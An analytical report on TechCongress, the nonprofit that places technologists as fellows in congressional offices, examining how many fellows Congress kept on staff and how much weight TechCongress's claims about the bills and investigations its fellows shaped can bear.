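# TechCongress's record: where its fellows served, what they worked on, and whether Congress kept the expertise

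## What TechCongress does and how it expects to change Congress

TechCongress is a nonprofit that places technologists (people with training or experience in computing, engineering or a related field) in offices of the United States Congress for about a year. TechCongress, not Congress, pays these fellows, who advise members and committees on subjects such as data privacy, cybersecurity, export controls and artificial intelligence. Travis Moore, a former House staffer, founded the organization in 2015, and it has had nearly 140 fellows so far (Khan, 2026, *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*). Moore's long-term aim is for Congress to employ technologists itself.

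### Who works for Congress, and who pays

Each member of the House and Senate runs a personal office and hires its staff, so Congress has no central hiring of policy staff. Moore called Congress "535 small businesses" in an interview with Bannan (2021), *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*. A legislative director usually runs a personal office's policy work with a few legislative assistants, who each cover several subjects. Committees have separate majority and minority staffs, which do most of the detailed drafting and investigating.

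Two of the jobs in TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) illustrate the difference. Dhruv Kathuria became a legislative assistant to Rep. Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, and his portfolio included labor, trade, manufacturing, telecommunications and emerging technologies. Rahul Hebbar joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on export controls for emerging technology, global technology standards and internet freedom.

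Moore (2021) told a House committee on modernizing Congress that most people get congressional jobs through connections or campaign work (*Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience*). His own father, who had worked in the Senate, got him his first internship in 2004. Newcomers then have to get by on an unpaid internship or a $28,000 salary, and mid-career engineers have no obvious way in. Moore's best estimate was that fewer than 20 of nearly 3,500 legislative staff, or under 0.6 percent, had a background in technology. This was a guess, and he was asking Congress to do more for fellowships, but he had looked for such staff.

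Fellowships are a side entrance. Congress allows outside organizations to pay people who work in its offices, and many do: the American Association for the Advancement of Science alone manages placements for more than 30 scientific societies. For its own fellows, TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* sets out the terms. TechCongress pays the whole stipend, and ethics rules forbid the host office to add to it. A Senate office must register its fellow with the Ethics Committee within 30 days and file again each quarter. The fellow follows the same ethics rules as staff. (Outside pay has its critics, whose case belongs with the investigations that fellows worked on.)

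Under ethics rules, a fellow also should not take the place of a full-time employee. TechCongress therefore does not send fellows to the same office two years in a row. This gives offices some incentive to hire technologists, though I suspect nobody designed it for that purpose. An office that has come to rely on its fellow cannot get a free successor from TechCongress the following January, so it must hire someone, find another sponsor or go without.

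### The 2013 vote and the first two fellows

In 2013 the House was voting on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a bill about how companies and the government share data on cyber threats. Moore was legislative director to Rep. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, and had to recommend how Waxman should vote. He needed to know what counts as personally identifiable information and what it would mean for the Department of Homeland Security or a private company to anonymize data. He looked for someone on the congressional staff who could explain this, found nobody, and asked a lobbyist for a technology company instead.

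Moore gave that account eight years later. At the launch, Roll Call's *Bridging Technology and Policy, One Fellow at a Time* gave a different prompt, the debate over surveillance by the National Security Agency. The two accounts are compatible, since in both Moore discovers that neither he nor his colleagues understood the technology they were dealing with, but only the later one mentions the lobbyist.

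Moore took his first meetings in January 2015 and expected funds by March or April, but did not have enough until November, he recalled in *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a profile by Siegel Family Endowment, one of TechCongress' funders. A crowdfunding campaign raised about $8,000 and brought a Washington Post profile, which helped Moore reach larger funders such as the Ford Foundation. The profile also helped connect him with New America, a Washington think tank, whose Open Technology Institute took the project in and gave it operational support. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) traces TechCongress to a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation program that had long brought medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year.

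TechCongress launched on October 1, 2015, with a plan for three fellows. Two started, chosen from more than 200 people who applied in three weeks, according to New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016). John Costello had researched Chinese defense and cyber issues, and JC Cannon had spent 16 years at Microsoft, mostly working on privacy. TechCongress lists Costello with the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee and Cannon with the Democratic staff of Ways and Means, so it has divided its fellows between the parties since the first cohort.

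### A fellowship, step by step

The main program now has two tracks, and fellows in both do the same work. The Congressional Innovation Fellowship runs from January to October and takes early-career people with two to six years' experience. The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship runs from January to December and takes people with eight years or more. For 2026, TechCongress offered senior fellows $96,750 and early-career fellows an annual rate of $73,500.

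TechCongress has changed whom it counts as a technologist. Khan writes that in its first years, the organization looked for degrees or experience in science and engineering. It has since taken journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists, and it now also recruits for climate and energy, government innovation, and science policy. This change matters when comparing early cohorts with recent ones.

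Applicants send two essays, a technology policy memo and a résumé without their name on it. According to TechCongress' *Selection Timeline*, a panel scores the anonymous applications, some candidates go on to a 20-minute interview, and fewer go on to a 45-minute one, followed by reference checks and offers. The panel looks for motivation, qualifications and what TechCongress calls translation. In the Bannan interview, Moore gave the example of explaining to a member of Congress how a cell phone stores and receives data.

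Fellows then go through three weeks of orientation. Sixteen fellows did so this January (TechCongress, 2026). In the first week, they learned about the structure of Congress, the jurisdictions of committees and the path of a bill. In the second, they learned to write memos and letters and to plan a hearing, and two former fellows discussed their own work on algorithmic accountability and a national privacy law. The group also toured the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research agency. At a reception on January 29, the fellows met staff from offices that might want a fellow.

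The fellows then look for a congressional office to host them. TechCongress sends their biographies to offices in both chambers, and the fellows also approach offices themselves. Each office decides how to interview candidates and makes an offer without asking TechCongress. An office may host only one fellow at a time. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* allots weeks four to six to the search and reports that no fellow has ever failed to find a place.

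TechCongress aims to place equal numbers of fellows with Democrats and Republicans, and had planned for up to ten in each party's offices in 2026. It placed 15. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists eight with Democrats, six with Republicans, and one with the House Appropriations Committee, for whom it gives no party. Ten of the 15 were in personal offices.

Fellows' daily work depends on the office. On TechCongress' *Meet the Fellows* page, Lars Schönander, who served on the Senate Small Business Committee in 2024, said he spent most of his time on policy research, which meant reading reports, questioning outside experts and, above all, writing and rewriting legislation. He also had some meetings, though fewer than he would have had in a personal office, and analyzed data, including federal procurement records that a colleague needed to answer questions about contracting. Crystal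 Grant, a geneticist who started in Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in 2020, chose oversight because her party was in the minority and its bills had little chance. She still worked on three bills, none of which were introduced.

Grant's experience seems typical. TechCongress warns applicants that a fellow rarely gets a law passed during the year, and it defines success mainly by what fellows learn and how clearly they see their next step. This is sensible to tell applicants, but it is much less useful for judging whether Congress got better at technology.

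### Proof of concept

TechCongress's theory of change begins with an office that would never pay for a computer scientist but may well accept one for free. Over the year, the fellow answers questions that the office used to take to lobbyists or never asked. When the fellowship ends, the office knows what it is about to lose, so it hires the fellow or someone with the same skill. *Conversion* here means a fellow's move onto the congressional payroll. *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, an account from the New America years, lists both parts of this theory among the program's objectives: to build capacity in the legislative branch and to prove the value of technical knowledge there.

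Each step can fail. The office has to find the money, and the fellow has to want the job at what Congress pays. Moore told the House committee that supply was not the problem, because 865 technologists had applied to TechCongress in a year. But they had applied for a fellowship with a stipend, training and help finding a place, and some of them would presumably turn down a legislative assistant's job. Offices also volunteer to host, so those that later hire a technologist may be the ones that already wanted one. Moore says that many once-skeptical offices are now open to hiring fellows, which, if right, would partly answer this concern.

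TechCongress has twice run a separate program based on the same reasoning. In 2020 it set up the one-time Congressional Digital Service Fellowship to help Congress work remotely during the pandemic. The House later created and funded its own digital service, which TechCongress counts as a success for the method. It may be, but Moore had told Bannan in January 2021 that everyone in Congress already agreed such a service should exist, and the leaders of both House parties had backed the proposal. The fellows probably helped work out what the service should look like, but they had less persuading to do than the phrase "proof of concept" implies.

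The other program was for experienced technologists to work in federal agencies, rather than Congress, on the 2023 executive order on AI. TechCongress announced it in 2024 as the *AI Safety Fellowship* and later renamed it the *AI Security Fellowship*. It was a single 12-month program with a $190,000 stipend, due to begin in August or September 2024. TechCongress planned for "several" fellows and named the departments of State, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security as possible hosts. One fellow, the former Boeing engineer Trishala Chaudhary, served in the Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies.

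It is unclear who funded the program. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* page lists grants of $450,000 in 2023 and again in 2026, both for general support, and does not mention the AI fellowship. TechCongress hoped the program would show agencies the value of permanent AI staff. The program did not add anyone to Congress's staff.

### From tour of duty to pipeline

Moore did not at first expect many fellows to stay. In 2015 he told Roll Call that some might, but that most would probably return to the technology world, and that this would be good. He wanted people who understood both technology and Congress, wherever they worked. In 2021 he still spoke with evident pride of a former fellow who had become head of security for Google Chrome.

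By 2023 Moore had changed his mind about the main goal. He told Siegel Family Endowment that the early model was for technologists to come in, work on some hard problems and go back to industry. But learning how Congress works takes a long time. An early-career fellow who spends six weeks on orientation and interviews has little more than eight months left in the office, and may be leaving just as the work starts to go well. So TechCongress stopped treating the fellowship as "a tour of duty" and made it a pipeline into staff jobs. It now brings each cohort together halfway through the year to talk about the job search, pays for career coaching and offers senior fellows an extra month's stipend. If the pipeline works, Congress will have lasting expertise on its own staff and will no longer need TechCongress, an outcome Moore says he is comfortable with.

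The change makes the organization's standard for success harder to meet. The fellow who went to Google met the 2015 standard but not the 2023 one, because Congress failed to keep him.

Moore explains the new standard with arithmetic in which a fellow produces one unit of work in the first year, three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth. One person who stays four years therefore produces 40 units (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), while four fellows who each stay one year produce 4, the same as one person who stays two years. If one fellow in four stays for three more years and the rest leave, the average fellow produces 10.75 units (1 + 39/4), about nine-tenths of them after the fellowship ends.

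The tripling is an illustration. Nobody measured it, and Moore does not say what a unit is. He supports it by noting that fellows and the staff around them often remark on how much more a person can do with time, which is plausible but doesn't establish the rate. If output doubled each year, four years would yield 15 units; if it grew by half each year, they would yield about 8. Staying would still produce more than leaving as long as people improve at all, but a tenfold advantage would justify much more effort on conversion than a twofold one.

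The sum also leaves out the person Congress could have hired instead of a former fellow, who would have learned the institution too. Fellows are extra help, because the rules say that they should not replace staff, but a former fellow on the payroll fills a staff job. Congress gains the difference between the two possible hires, and Moore's numbers describe only the former fellow.

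## How many fellows were placed, and how many stayed

According to TechCongress's published totals, slightly more than a quarter of its fellows have gone on to a job in Congress, though the totals do not quite agree with each other. TechCongress has also published its fellows' names and offices, so an outsider can check the number of placements, but not the number of hires.

### Counting the fellows

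TechCongress placed two fellows in 2016. Its total reached 13 in 2018, 65 in early 2022, 123 by mid-2025 and, by its own count, 130 in December 2025. TechCongress' *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, a list of alumni by cohort, supports the early figures. It has 95 entries up to June 2023 for 94 people, because Leisel Bogan is listed twice, once for a Senate office and once for the digital service program. It lists 16 fellows for 2020 and six for 2021, which matches New America's *22*, where Moore writes that 22 technologists had been sent to Congress since the pandemic began.

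Adding the 13 fellows TechCongress placed in 2024 and the 14 it placed in 2025 brings the total to 122. In mid-2025 TechCongress gave the total as 123. An intern named You, who helped release the organization's first Impact Report that year, gave the same figure. *TechCongress*, a profile on the jobs site Tech Jobs for Good that also lists the 2025 Impact Report, puts it at "over 123". The extra person may be Trishala Chaudhary, the AI fellow at the Energy Department, though TechCongress describes all 123 as having served in Congress.

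The figure of 130 is harder to explain, because no new cohort started between the summer and December. A later version of the same announcement says "over 130", which is further off. Someone probably rounded up. Adding the 2026 cohort brings the number of names to 137, which fits the "nearly 140" that Khan gave in June 2026 and roughly fits the 140 in Roll Call that February.

Of the 16 fellows who came to orientation in 2026, 15 appear in TechCongress's list of placements. The sixteenth is missing without explanation. TechCongress had hoped for 20. The 15 fellows were still its largest single class on record, but it placed 20 fellows a year in 2022 and 2023, when it had two classes of ten each year.

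TechCongress dropped its second yearly class in 2024. It traces the decision to a staff retreat in April 2023, where the team discussed feedback from fellows who had finished the program. They wanted to improve the fellowship, respond to the growth of AI and leave themselves time to plan, so they decided to test "one larger class" each January. The larger class had 13 people, so the yearly intake fell by about a third. Intake has not recovered, and the single January class is now the normal arrangement.

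### Where they served

The Senate has hosted 75 fellows and the House 57. These counts leave out the four digital service fellows of 2020 and one 2021 fellow whose office the alumni list omits. The Senate has 100 members and the House 435, so a senator has been much more likely than a representative to host a fellow. Recently, though, most fellows have gone to the House. The Senate took 65 of 103 fellows through 2024, but five of 14 in 2025 and five of 15 in 2026.

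Fellows have had 81 placements in personal offices, 50 with committees, and one at the House Digital Service. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which oversees federal technology and cybersecurity, has hosted nine fellows, more than any other committee. Among personal offices, Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has hosted five.

Assignments in the two latest cohorts varied widely. In 2025 Shourya Jain worked on the electric grid for Rep. Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, while Pauls Toma covered blockchain and AI for Republicans on a House Appropriations subcommittee. Sabelo Mhlambi worked on intellectual property and antitrust for the Democrats on House Judiciary. In 2026 Katherine Jin took on data centers and AI regulation for Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, and Jeremy Yu took on power transmission and data centers for Rep. Julie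 Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican. La Chiara Landrum has a different kind of job, helping the House Appropriations Committee keep track of its own proceedings.

In its profile on Diversify Tech, another jobs site, TechCongress claims to have placed equal numbers with each party "in recent years". That is about right, since the split was seven and seven in 2025 and nearly even in 2026. Over the whole record, however, Democrats received more placements. In personal offices, 51 placements were with Democrats and 30 with Republicans. TechCongress does not say which party some committee placements were with, but even if all of those were Republican, Democrats would lead by 67 to 64 overall, and the real gap is presumably wider.

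### How many Congress hired

Two of the four fellows in the 2017 class stayed with the Democratic senators who had hosted them. Christopher Soghoian stayed with Ron Wyden of Oregon, and Sunmin Kim stayed with Brian Schatz of Hawaii. Soghoian and Kim are the two hires in the first row below.

| Date | Fellows placed | Fellows hired to date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| 2022 | 65 | 15 or about 20 | 23% or 31% |
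| Mid-2025 | 123 | 30 | 24% |
| December 2025 | 130 | 35 | 27% |

The two figures for 2022 come from trade publications covering the same grant. MeriTalk reported 15 conversions and FedScoop about 20. TechCongress reposted both articles side by side.

The shares for 2022 and mid-2025 are slightly too low, because they include people who were still in their fellowships. Without the ten fellows who had started in January 2022, that year's rate would be 27 percent using MeriTalk's count of 15 hires, or 36 percent using FedScoop's count of 20. The mid-2025 rate is about 28 percent without the 14 fellows then serving, and the December rate is 29 percent using the 122 fellows TechCongress names instead of its rounded 130. So the rate has held steady since 2022 if MeriTalk was right, and has fallen if FedScoop was.

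TechCongress describes the 35 as alumni "serving as staffers", which is almost certainly wrong. It got the number by adding the five fellows hired in 2025 to the 30 who had ever moved into staff jobs, without subtracting anyone who had left. Joel Burke, for example, has probably left, since he now works for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. He began his fellowship in January 2022 with Rep. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican. In an essay for TechCongress, he calls himself a staffer who worked in both chambers and describes advising Sen. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, during the Senate's 2023 AI forums.

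TechCongress's totals don't include how long fellows served, so the record doesn't show how many reach the third and fourth years that Moore's tripling illustration depends on.

The hires of 2025 are the best documented. Five of that year's 14 fellows (36 percent) took staff jobs. Four stayed where they had served: Dhruv Kathuria with Rep. Jan Schakowsky, Rahul Hebbar with House Foreign Affairs, Ilona Bodnar with Senate Homeland Security and Joshua Chavez with Rep. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican. The fifth, Connor Sandagata, moved from Rounds's office to that of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican. Lummis also had a fellow that year, Matt Burtell, who worked on AI and competition policy. If Sandagata in effect replaced him, her office followed a fellow with a staff hire, as TechCongress hopes offices will do.

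Some of these jobs are broad. Chavez covers trade and telecommunications as well as defense technology and cybersecurity, and Sandagata covers export controls and data center permits as well as AI. This is normal for Congress. Irwin (2026), in the AI newsletter Transformer, found that apparently no House member had a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to recruit the first. Bodnar's committee job, which covers quantum computing, AI, cybersecurity and technology procurement, is closer to pure technology policy.

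Offices that hire a fellow still seem to want free ones. Wyden has hosted four more since Soghoian, and Schatz three more since Kim. House Foreign Affairs Republicans, whose committee hired Hebbar to work on export controls, got another fellow for export controls in 2026. These repeat placements also mean that TechCongress cannot be strict about its rule against sending fellows to the same office two years in a row. Rounds's office and the Republican staff of the House select committee on China also hosted fellows in both 2025 and 2026, and Warner's office took one each January from 2022 to 2024. This weakens the incentive the rule would otherwise give offices to hire their fellows.

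### The plan for 60

In 2022 the Knight Foundation gave TechCongress $2.5 million toward placing up to 120 more fellows. According to reports TechCongress reposted, it planned to grow to 24 fellows a year and hoped Congress would hire a third of them. Forty hires from the 120, added to the roughly 20 FedScoop had already counted, would put 60 technologists in key advisory positions. After that, TechCongress might turn to other institutions, such as the courts.

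The grant could not have paid for all 120 fellows. Split evenly, it comes to less than $21,000 each, about a third of what an early-career fellow now receives over ten months.

TechCongress has placed 72 fellows since the plan, counting the class of 2026, and has never reached 24 in a year. Its conversion rate was closer to the target of a third, which would be 19 of the 57 fellows who started before 2026. Between the announcement and December 2025, Congress hired 15 or 20 more fellows, depending on whether the starting figure was 20 or 15. A few of them may have come from earlier cohorts. The plan fell short mainly because there were too few fellows. The move to a single class made this worse, although two classes of ten would not have been enough either.

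Moore restated the goal in a 2023 Siegel Family Endowment profile, saying that Congress needed about 60 technologists on staff by 2026 to have at least one present whenever staff discussed any policy. The profile puts the number at the time at "just under 30" and credits TechCongress for it. It is unclear whom that figure includes. If it meant former fellows, Congress hired hardly any between fall 2023 and mid-2025, when TechCongress's total was 30, even though at least 23 fellows finished in that period. If it meant all technologists on staff, some had arrived by other routes, and the figure is not comparable with the 30 or the 35.

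The goal cannot be met in 2026 on either reading. Even if none of the 35 people hired by December 2025 had quit, Congress would be 25 short, and the 15 fellows who served in 2026 are too few to make up the difference.

The bigger problem is that the plan added new hires to old ones as if all of them would stay. The number of former fellows on staff is roughly the number hired each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. To keep 60 on staff, Congress would need them to stay an average of 12 years at the 2025 rate of five hires a year, or seven and a half years at the Knight plan's rate of eight. If they left sooner, the total could level off well below 60 even if TechCongress met every annual target.

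The number of technologists Congress started with is also uncertain. FedScoop reported that seven of about 3,500 congressional staff had formal technical training in 2015. Moore's 2021 estimate of fewer than 20 was for staff with "backgrounds and training" in technology, a slightly different criterion. Neither figure comes from a survey. They are also hard to reconcile with the hiring totals, since Congress had supposedly hired 15 or 20 former fellows by the spring of 2022. Unless many of those hires came in the year before that, either former fellows were most of the technologists in Congress or a good number of them had already left.

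### The alumni who left

Fellows who leave Congress may still work elsewhere in government. John Costello, one of the first two fellows, later took a post in the executive branch. Victoria Houed, a software engineer, served her fellowship in House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office, then went to Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to TechCongress, she next became director of AI policy and strategy in the Commerce Department's Office of the Under Secretary for Economic Affairs. She now works on a way to apply for government benefits by text message.

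TechCongress claims that about two-thirds of its fellows follow paths like these, but it has worded the claim two ways. On its Diversify Tech profile, it says over two-thirds "stay in the public sector". In the article on Houed, it says two-thirds work in "the public sector and social impact spaces", which could include almost any nonprofit.

Two-thirds of 123 fellows is 82. Congress had hired 30 fellows by mid-2025, so another 52 would need to have worked for federal agencies, states, cities or other public bodies for the narrower claim to hold. That is possible, but TechCongress has named only a few. Several of the alumni it has profiled fit only the broader wording. According to the biographies published alongside You's essay, Crystal Grant is a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank. Lars Schönander returned to the Foundation for American Innovation, the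 think tank where he had worked before his fellowship, and planned to start an MBA. Julie Lin, a hardware engineer who served in 2022, told TechCongress that she had since worked with nonprofits and foundations and that she and another former fellow were building a tool to trace who influences legislation.

The answer also depends on the date. Houed worked outside government at Schmidt Futures and inside it at Commerce, and Burke would have counted as a public-sector worker until he joined Mozilla. Neither version of the claim includes a date or a list of jobs. The careers that TechCongress has described make the broader version plausible, though organizations tend to profile alumni who suit their mission.

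## The bills and investigations that fellows worked on

On its website, TechCongress credits its fellows with work on a Senate hearing, two investigations, recommendations for modernizing the House, and a law against forced labor. It does not name the fellows. Judging these claims requires knowing who vouches for them, what the fellow did, what came of it, and whether it would have happened anyway. The best-documented case is a House antitrust investigation, because the committee's own report lists a fellow among its staff.

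| Work | Outcome | Fellow | Who describes the fellow's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic broadband money | Law | Victoria Houed | Houed and TechCongress |
| Defense bill amendments | Law | Joel Burke | Burke |
| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | Law | Not named | TechCongress |
| National Secure Data Service Act | Law | Not named | TechCongress |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Bill, approved in committee | Lacey Strahm | TechCongress |
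| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Bill, never left committee | B Cavello | TechCongress |
| Antitrust investigation | Report | Anna Lenhart | The House committee and Lenhart |
| Small-business research grants | Report and hearing | Lars Schönander | Schönander |
| Racial bias in health data and devices | Oversight letters | Crystal Grant | Grant |
| Frances Haugen's allegations | Investigation | Not named | TechCongress |
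| Sam Altman's testimony | Hearing | Not named | TechCongress |

For all four laws, the evidence of a fellow's role comes from TechCongress or its alumni.

### The antitrust investigation

In June 2019 the House Judiciary Committee began investigating the market power of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Over 16 months its antitrust subcommittee collected 1,287,997 documents and communications, interviewed more than 240 people and took submissions from 60 antitrust experts, according to its report, *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020). The four companies' chief executives testified for nearly six hours. The Democratic staff released the report in October 2020, and the full committee adopted it in April 2021.

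The report lists nine subcommittee staff members. Anna Lenhart, listed as "Technologist", is the only one with a technical title. Five of the other eight were lawyers, including Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Lenhart was a 2020 fellow, so she arrived at least half a year after the inquiry began.

The list doesn't show what Lenhart did. The report has chapters on app stores, mobile operating systems, cloud computing and voice assistants, and it recommends making rival services work with one another. A group of lawyers would presumably want a technologist's help with all of these. In *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, Lenhart (2026) recalls that the executives were caught off guard by how specific the questions were. She says she had "a front-row seat" to work led by committee staff, a modest claim from someone named in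 the report, which makes the rest of her account easier to believe.

The investigation would have gone ahead without her, since it was well under way when she arrived and the committee had 14 legal fellows as well as its own lawyers. She may have improved the technical questions and chapters, which is what TechCongress says its fellows are for.

The report did lead to bills. In June 2021 the Judiciary Committee approved six, and four of them closely followed its main recommendations:

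- The American Choice and Innovation Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products.
- The Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have made them give up businesses that created conflicts of interest.
- The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act would have made it harder for them to buy competitors.
- The ACCESS Act would have required them to let users move their data and to work with competing services.

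None of the four bills got a vote on the House floor. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved its own version of the first in January 2022, by 16 votes to 6, but the full Senate never voted on it. TechCongress's alumni list includes fellows from both the 2021–22 and June 2022 classes who served with that committee's antitrust subcommittee, but it does not show whether they worked on the bill.

The other two bills became law in December 2022 as part of a large spending package. One raised the fees companies pay when they report big mergers, and the other made it easier for state attorneys general to keep their antitrust cases in the courts they choose. These changes are useful but are a small part of the report's recommendations.

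### Privacy and algorithms

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited the data companies could collect, let people see and delete what companies held on them, and overridden most state privacy laws. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022, but it never reached the House floor. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, raised California's objection that it would weaken the state's own law, and the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee did not support it. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2023.

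TechCongress had Lacey Strahm teach the 2026 fellows about national privacy legislation, as an example of the fellowship "at its peak". Strahm served with the committee's Republican staff under Rep. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, one of the privacy bill's main authors, but probably arrived too late to contribute much to the original drafting. Strahm's class started in June 2022, and a full draft of the bill came out on June 3. If that class followed the 2026 schedule, with up to two months of interviews after orientation, Strahm joined the committee between late June and late August and may have missed the July vote. Strahm could still have worked on the failed effort to get the bill to the floor, and perhaps on late changes.

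Lenhart was closer to the drafting. By 2022 her fellowship had ended and she was an aide to Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the committee. She again credits committee staff with leading the work. Her role is better evidence of the value of keeping fellows in Congress after their fellowships than of what they do in their first year.

B Cavello covered algorithmic accountability at the same orientation. Cavello was a 2021 fellow with Sen. Ron Wyden, the lead Senate sponsor of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to assess the effects of automated systems they use for decisions such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Wyden first introduced the bill in 2019 and brought back a much-expanded version in February 2022, but neither version left committee. Cavello was in the office for much of the time between the two and probably played a real role in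 the rewrite.

### What fellows say they did

Of the fellows who have described their own work, Lars Schönander gives the most specific account. He worked for Sen. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, on the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which federal agencies fund research at small companies. He writes for TechCongress that he used public records to help find companies in the program with risky foreign connections. At a hearing in March 2025, Ernst named a company whose chief executive sat on the boards of investment vehicles associated with a Chinese state-owned bank. In May, Ernst's office released a report he had worked on, which Bloomberg and Politico covered. He had started in January 2024, so the hearing and the report both came after a standard fellowship would have ended. A 2022 law already required agencies to screen applicants for such risks. Finding these companies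 still took a search of public records, and Schönander says congressional offices rarely have anyone who can do that kind of data work.

Crystal Grant, the geneticist in Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, writes that her research on statistical methods led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to correct its estimates of how likely people of color were to die from COVID. She also says that her work on racial bias in medical devices led the Food and Drug Administration to act. The list of pandemic achievements that Moore wrote for New America includes the CDC correction, but he may have heard about it from her.

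The device case shows how hard it is to establish cause. Grant may mean pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. In December 2020, a study in the New England Journal of Medicine reported that they missed low oxygen levels more often in Black patients. Warren and two other senators wrote to the agency in January 2021, and it issued a warning in February. The letter may have sped up the warning, but the agency also had the study to act on.

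Victoria Houed, who served in Pelosi's office, counts $7 billion for internet access among her accomplishments. She probably means the December 2020 relief law, which provided about that amount. She told TechCongress that she "got to be in the room when that happened". Moore claims more, writing that fellows authored the technology provisions of the relief packages. Houed's version is more believable, because party leaders negotiated those packages and broadband money had plenty of support while schools were closed and people were working from home. She may well have influenced how the provisions were written. She also worked on the Accessible, Affordable Internet for All Act, a much larger broadband bill that never passed on its own.

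Joel Burke writes for TechCongress that amendments he drafted went into the annual defense authorization bill and became law. This is the clearest claim by any fellow to have written part of a statute, but he doesn't identify the amendments. He says his experience at an AI startup informed several defense amendments and his work for Sen. Mike Rounds, though he probably worked for Rounds after his fellowship. Other amendments could date from the fellowship, when he covered defense for Rep. August Pfluger.

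Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year and attaches many unrelated measures to it, so the bill gives a junior aide an unusually good chance of getting something into law. Rounds also sits on the Armed Services Committee. Burke deserves some credit for using the opportunity, but without the text of his amendments, it's unclear whether they changed policy or asked the Pentagon for a report.

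### Claims without a name

TechCongress says that fellows helped organize the Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified about AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), lists nine senators as present at the hearing on May 16, 2023. None of the fellows who started that January worked for any of them. Sen. Jon Ossoff, one of the nine, had a fellow from the class that started in June, after the hearing. Divya Goel joined the staff of a Judiciary subcommittee in June 2022, but it was not the one that held the hearing, and a ten-month fellowship would have ended before the hearing took place.

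The claim about Frances Haugen has a similar problem. Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave Congress internal documents and testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee in October 2021. TechCongress credits fellows with "managing the investigation" into her allegations. The nearest match on its alumni list is Alice Hau, who served with the full committee's Republican staff in 2021–22, when Democrats ran the investigation. Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired both hearings, and Collin Anderson had been a fellow in his office in 2018. If Anderson stayed on, one former fellow could account for both claims, which would again be evidence about conversion. Either way, Haugen's documents were already causing a scandal, and a hearing was almost certain.

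TechCongress has changed how it describes its fellows' work on the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bans imports from China's Xinjiang region unless companies can show that the goods were made without forced labor. A fellowship notice posted by DemCast USA (2022) listed "working on" the act as an achievement, while TechCongress's website now says "driving enactment". The act had been law for a year when the notice appeared, so the fellows' role cannot have changed since then.

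*‘The Liberty of Democracy Is a Complicated Undertaking’* (Wilt, 2022) tells the history of the act from interviews with more than two dozen people involved. Wilt credits the idea of a region-wide ban to Scott Flipse, a longtime human rights specialist on the staff of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. The commission's staff drafted the bill after a hearing in October 2019, and its leaders introduced it in March 2020. It became law on December 23, 2021. The fellow was most likely Geoffrey Cain, a journalist who had written a book about surveillance in Xinjiang. He joined the Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2021, at least nine months after the bill was introduced. He could have helped it pass, but human rights groups, labor advocates and China hawks in both parties were already pushing for it, so "working on" seems the fairer description.

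TechCongress says only that fellows contributed to the National Secure Data Service Act, which became part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. It describes the act as creating a secure system for agencies to share data, but the law only set up a demonstration project at the National Science Foundation to test how such a service might work. A federal commission had proposed the service in 2017, and Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill in 2021. TechCongress lists Beyer's office as a host but doesn't say who served there. The alumni list gives no office for one 2021 fellow, Ellie Sakhaee. If she worked for Beyer, the claim is probably sound.

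Members of the House Modernization Committee issued its recommendations, so the claim that fellows issued them is odd. In his testimony, Moore thanked the committee for hosting the digital service fellows, who presumably contributed to its work.

TechCongress has not linked any 2025 or 2026 fellow to a particular AI bill. It says the 2025 class supported legislation on generative AI, age verification and cybersecurity, and it lists the subjects each 2026 fellow was assigned. Matthew McMillan joined Trahan's office this year to work on consumer protection and privacy. In June, Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing the most advanced AI models, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Given McMillan's assignment, working in the same office is weak evidence of having helped with the draft.

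### Who pays for the help

If fellows do influence legislation, it matters who pays them. Politico published two investigations of fellows' funding in 2023, both about programs other than TechCongress. In October it reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the article in Fortune, called this covert influence and stressed the foundation's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics worried that such fellows would shift Congress's attention from harms AI was already causing to speculative ones.

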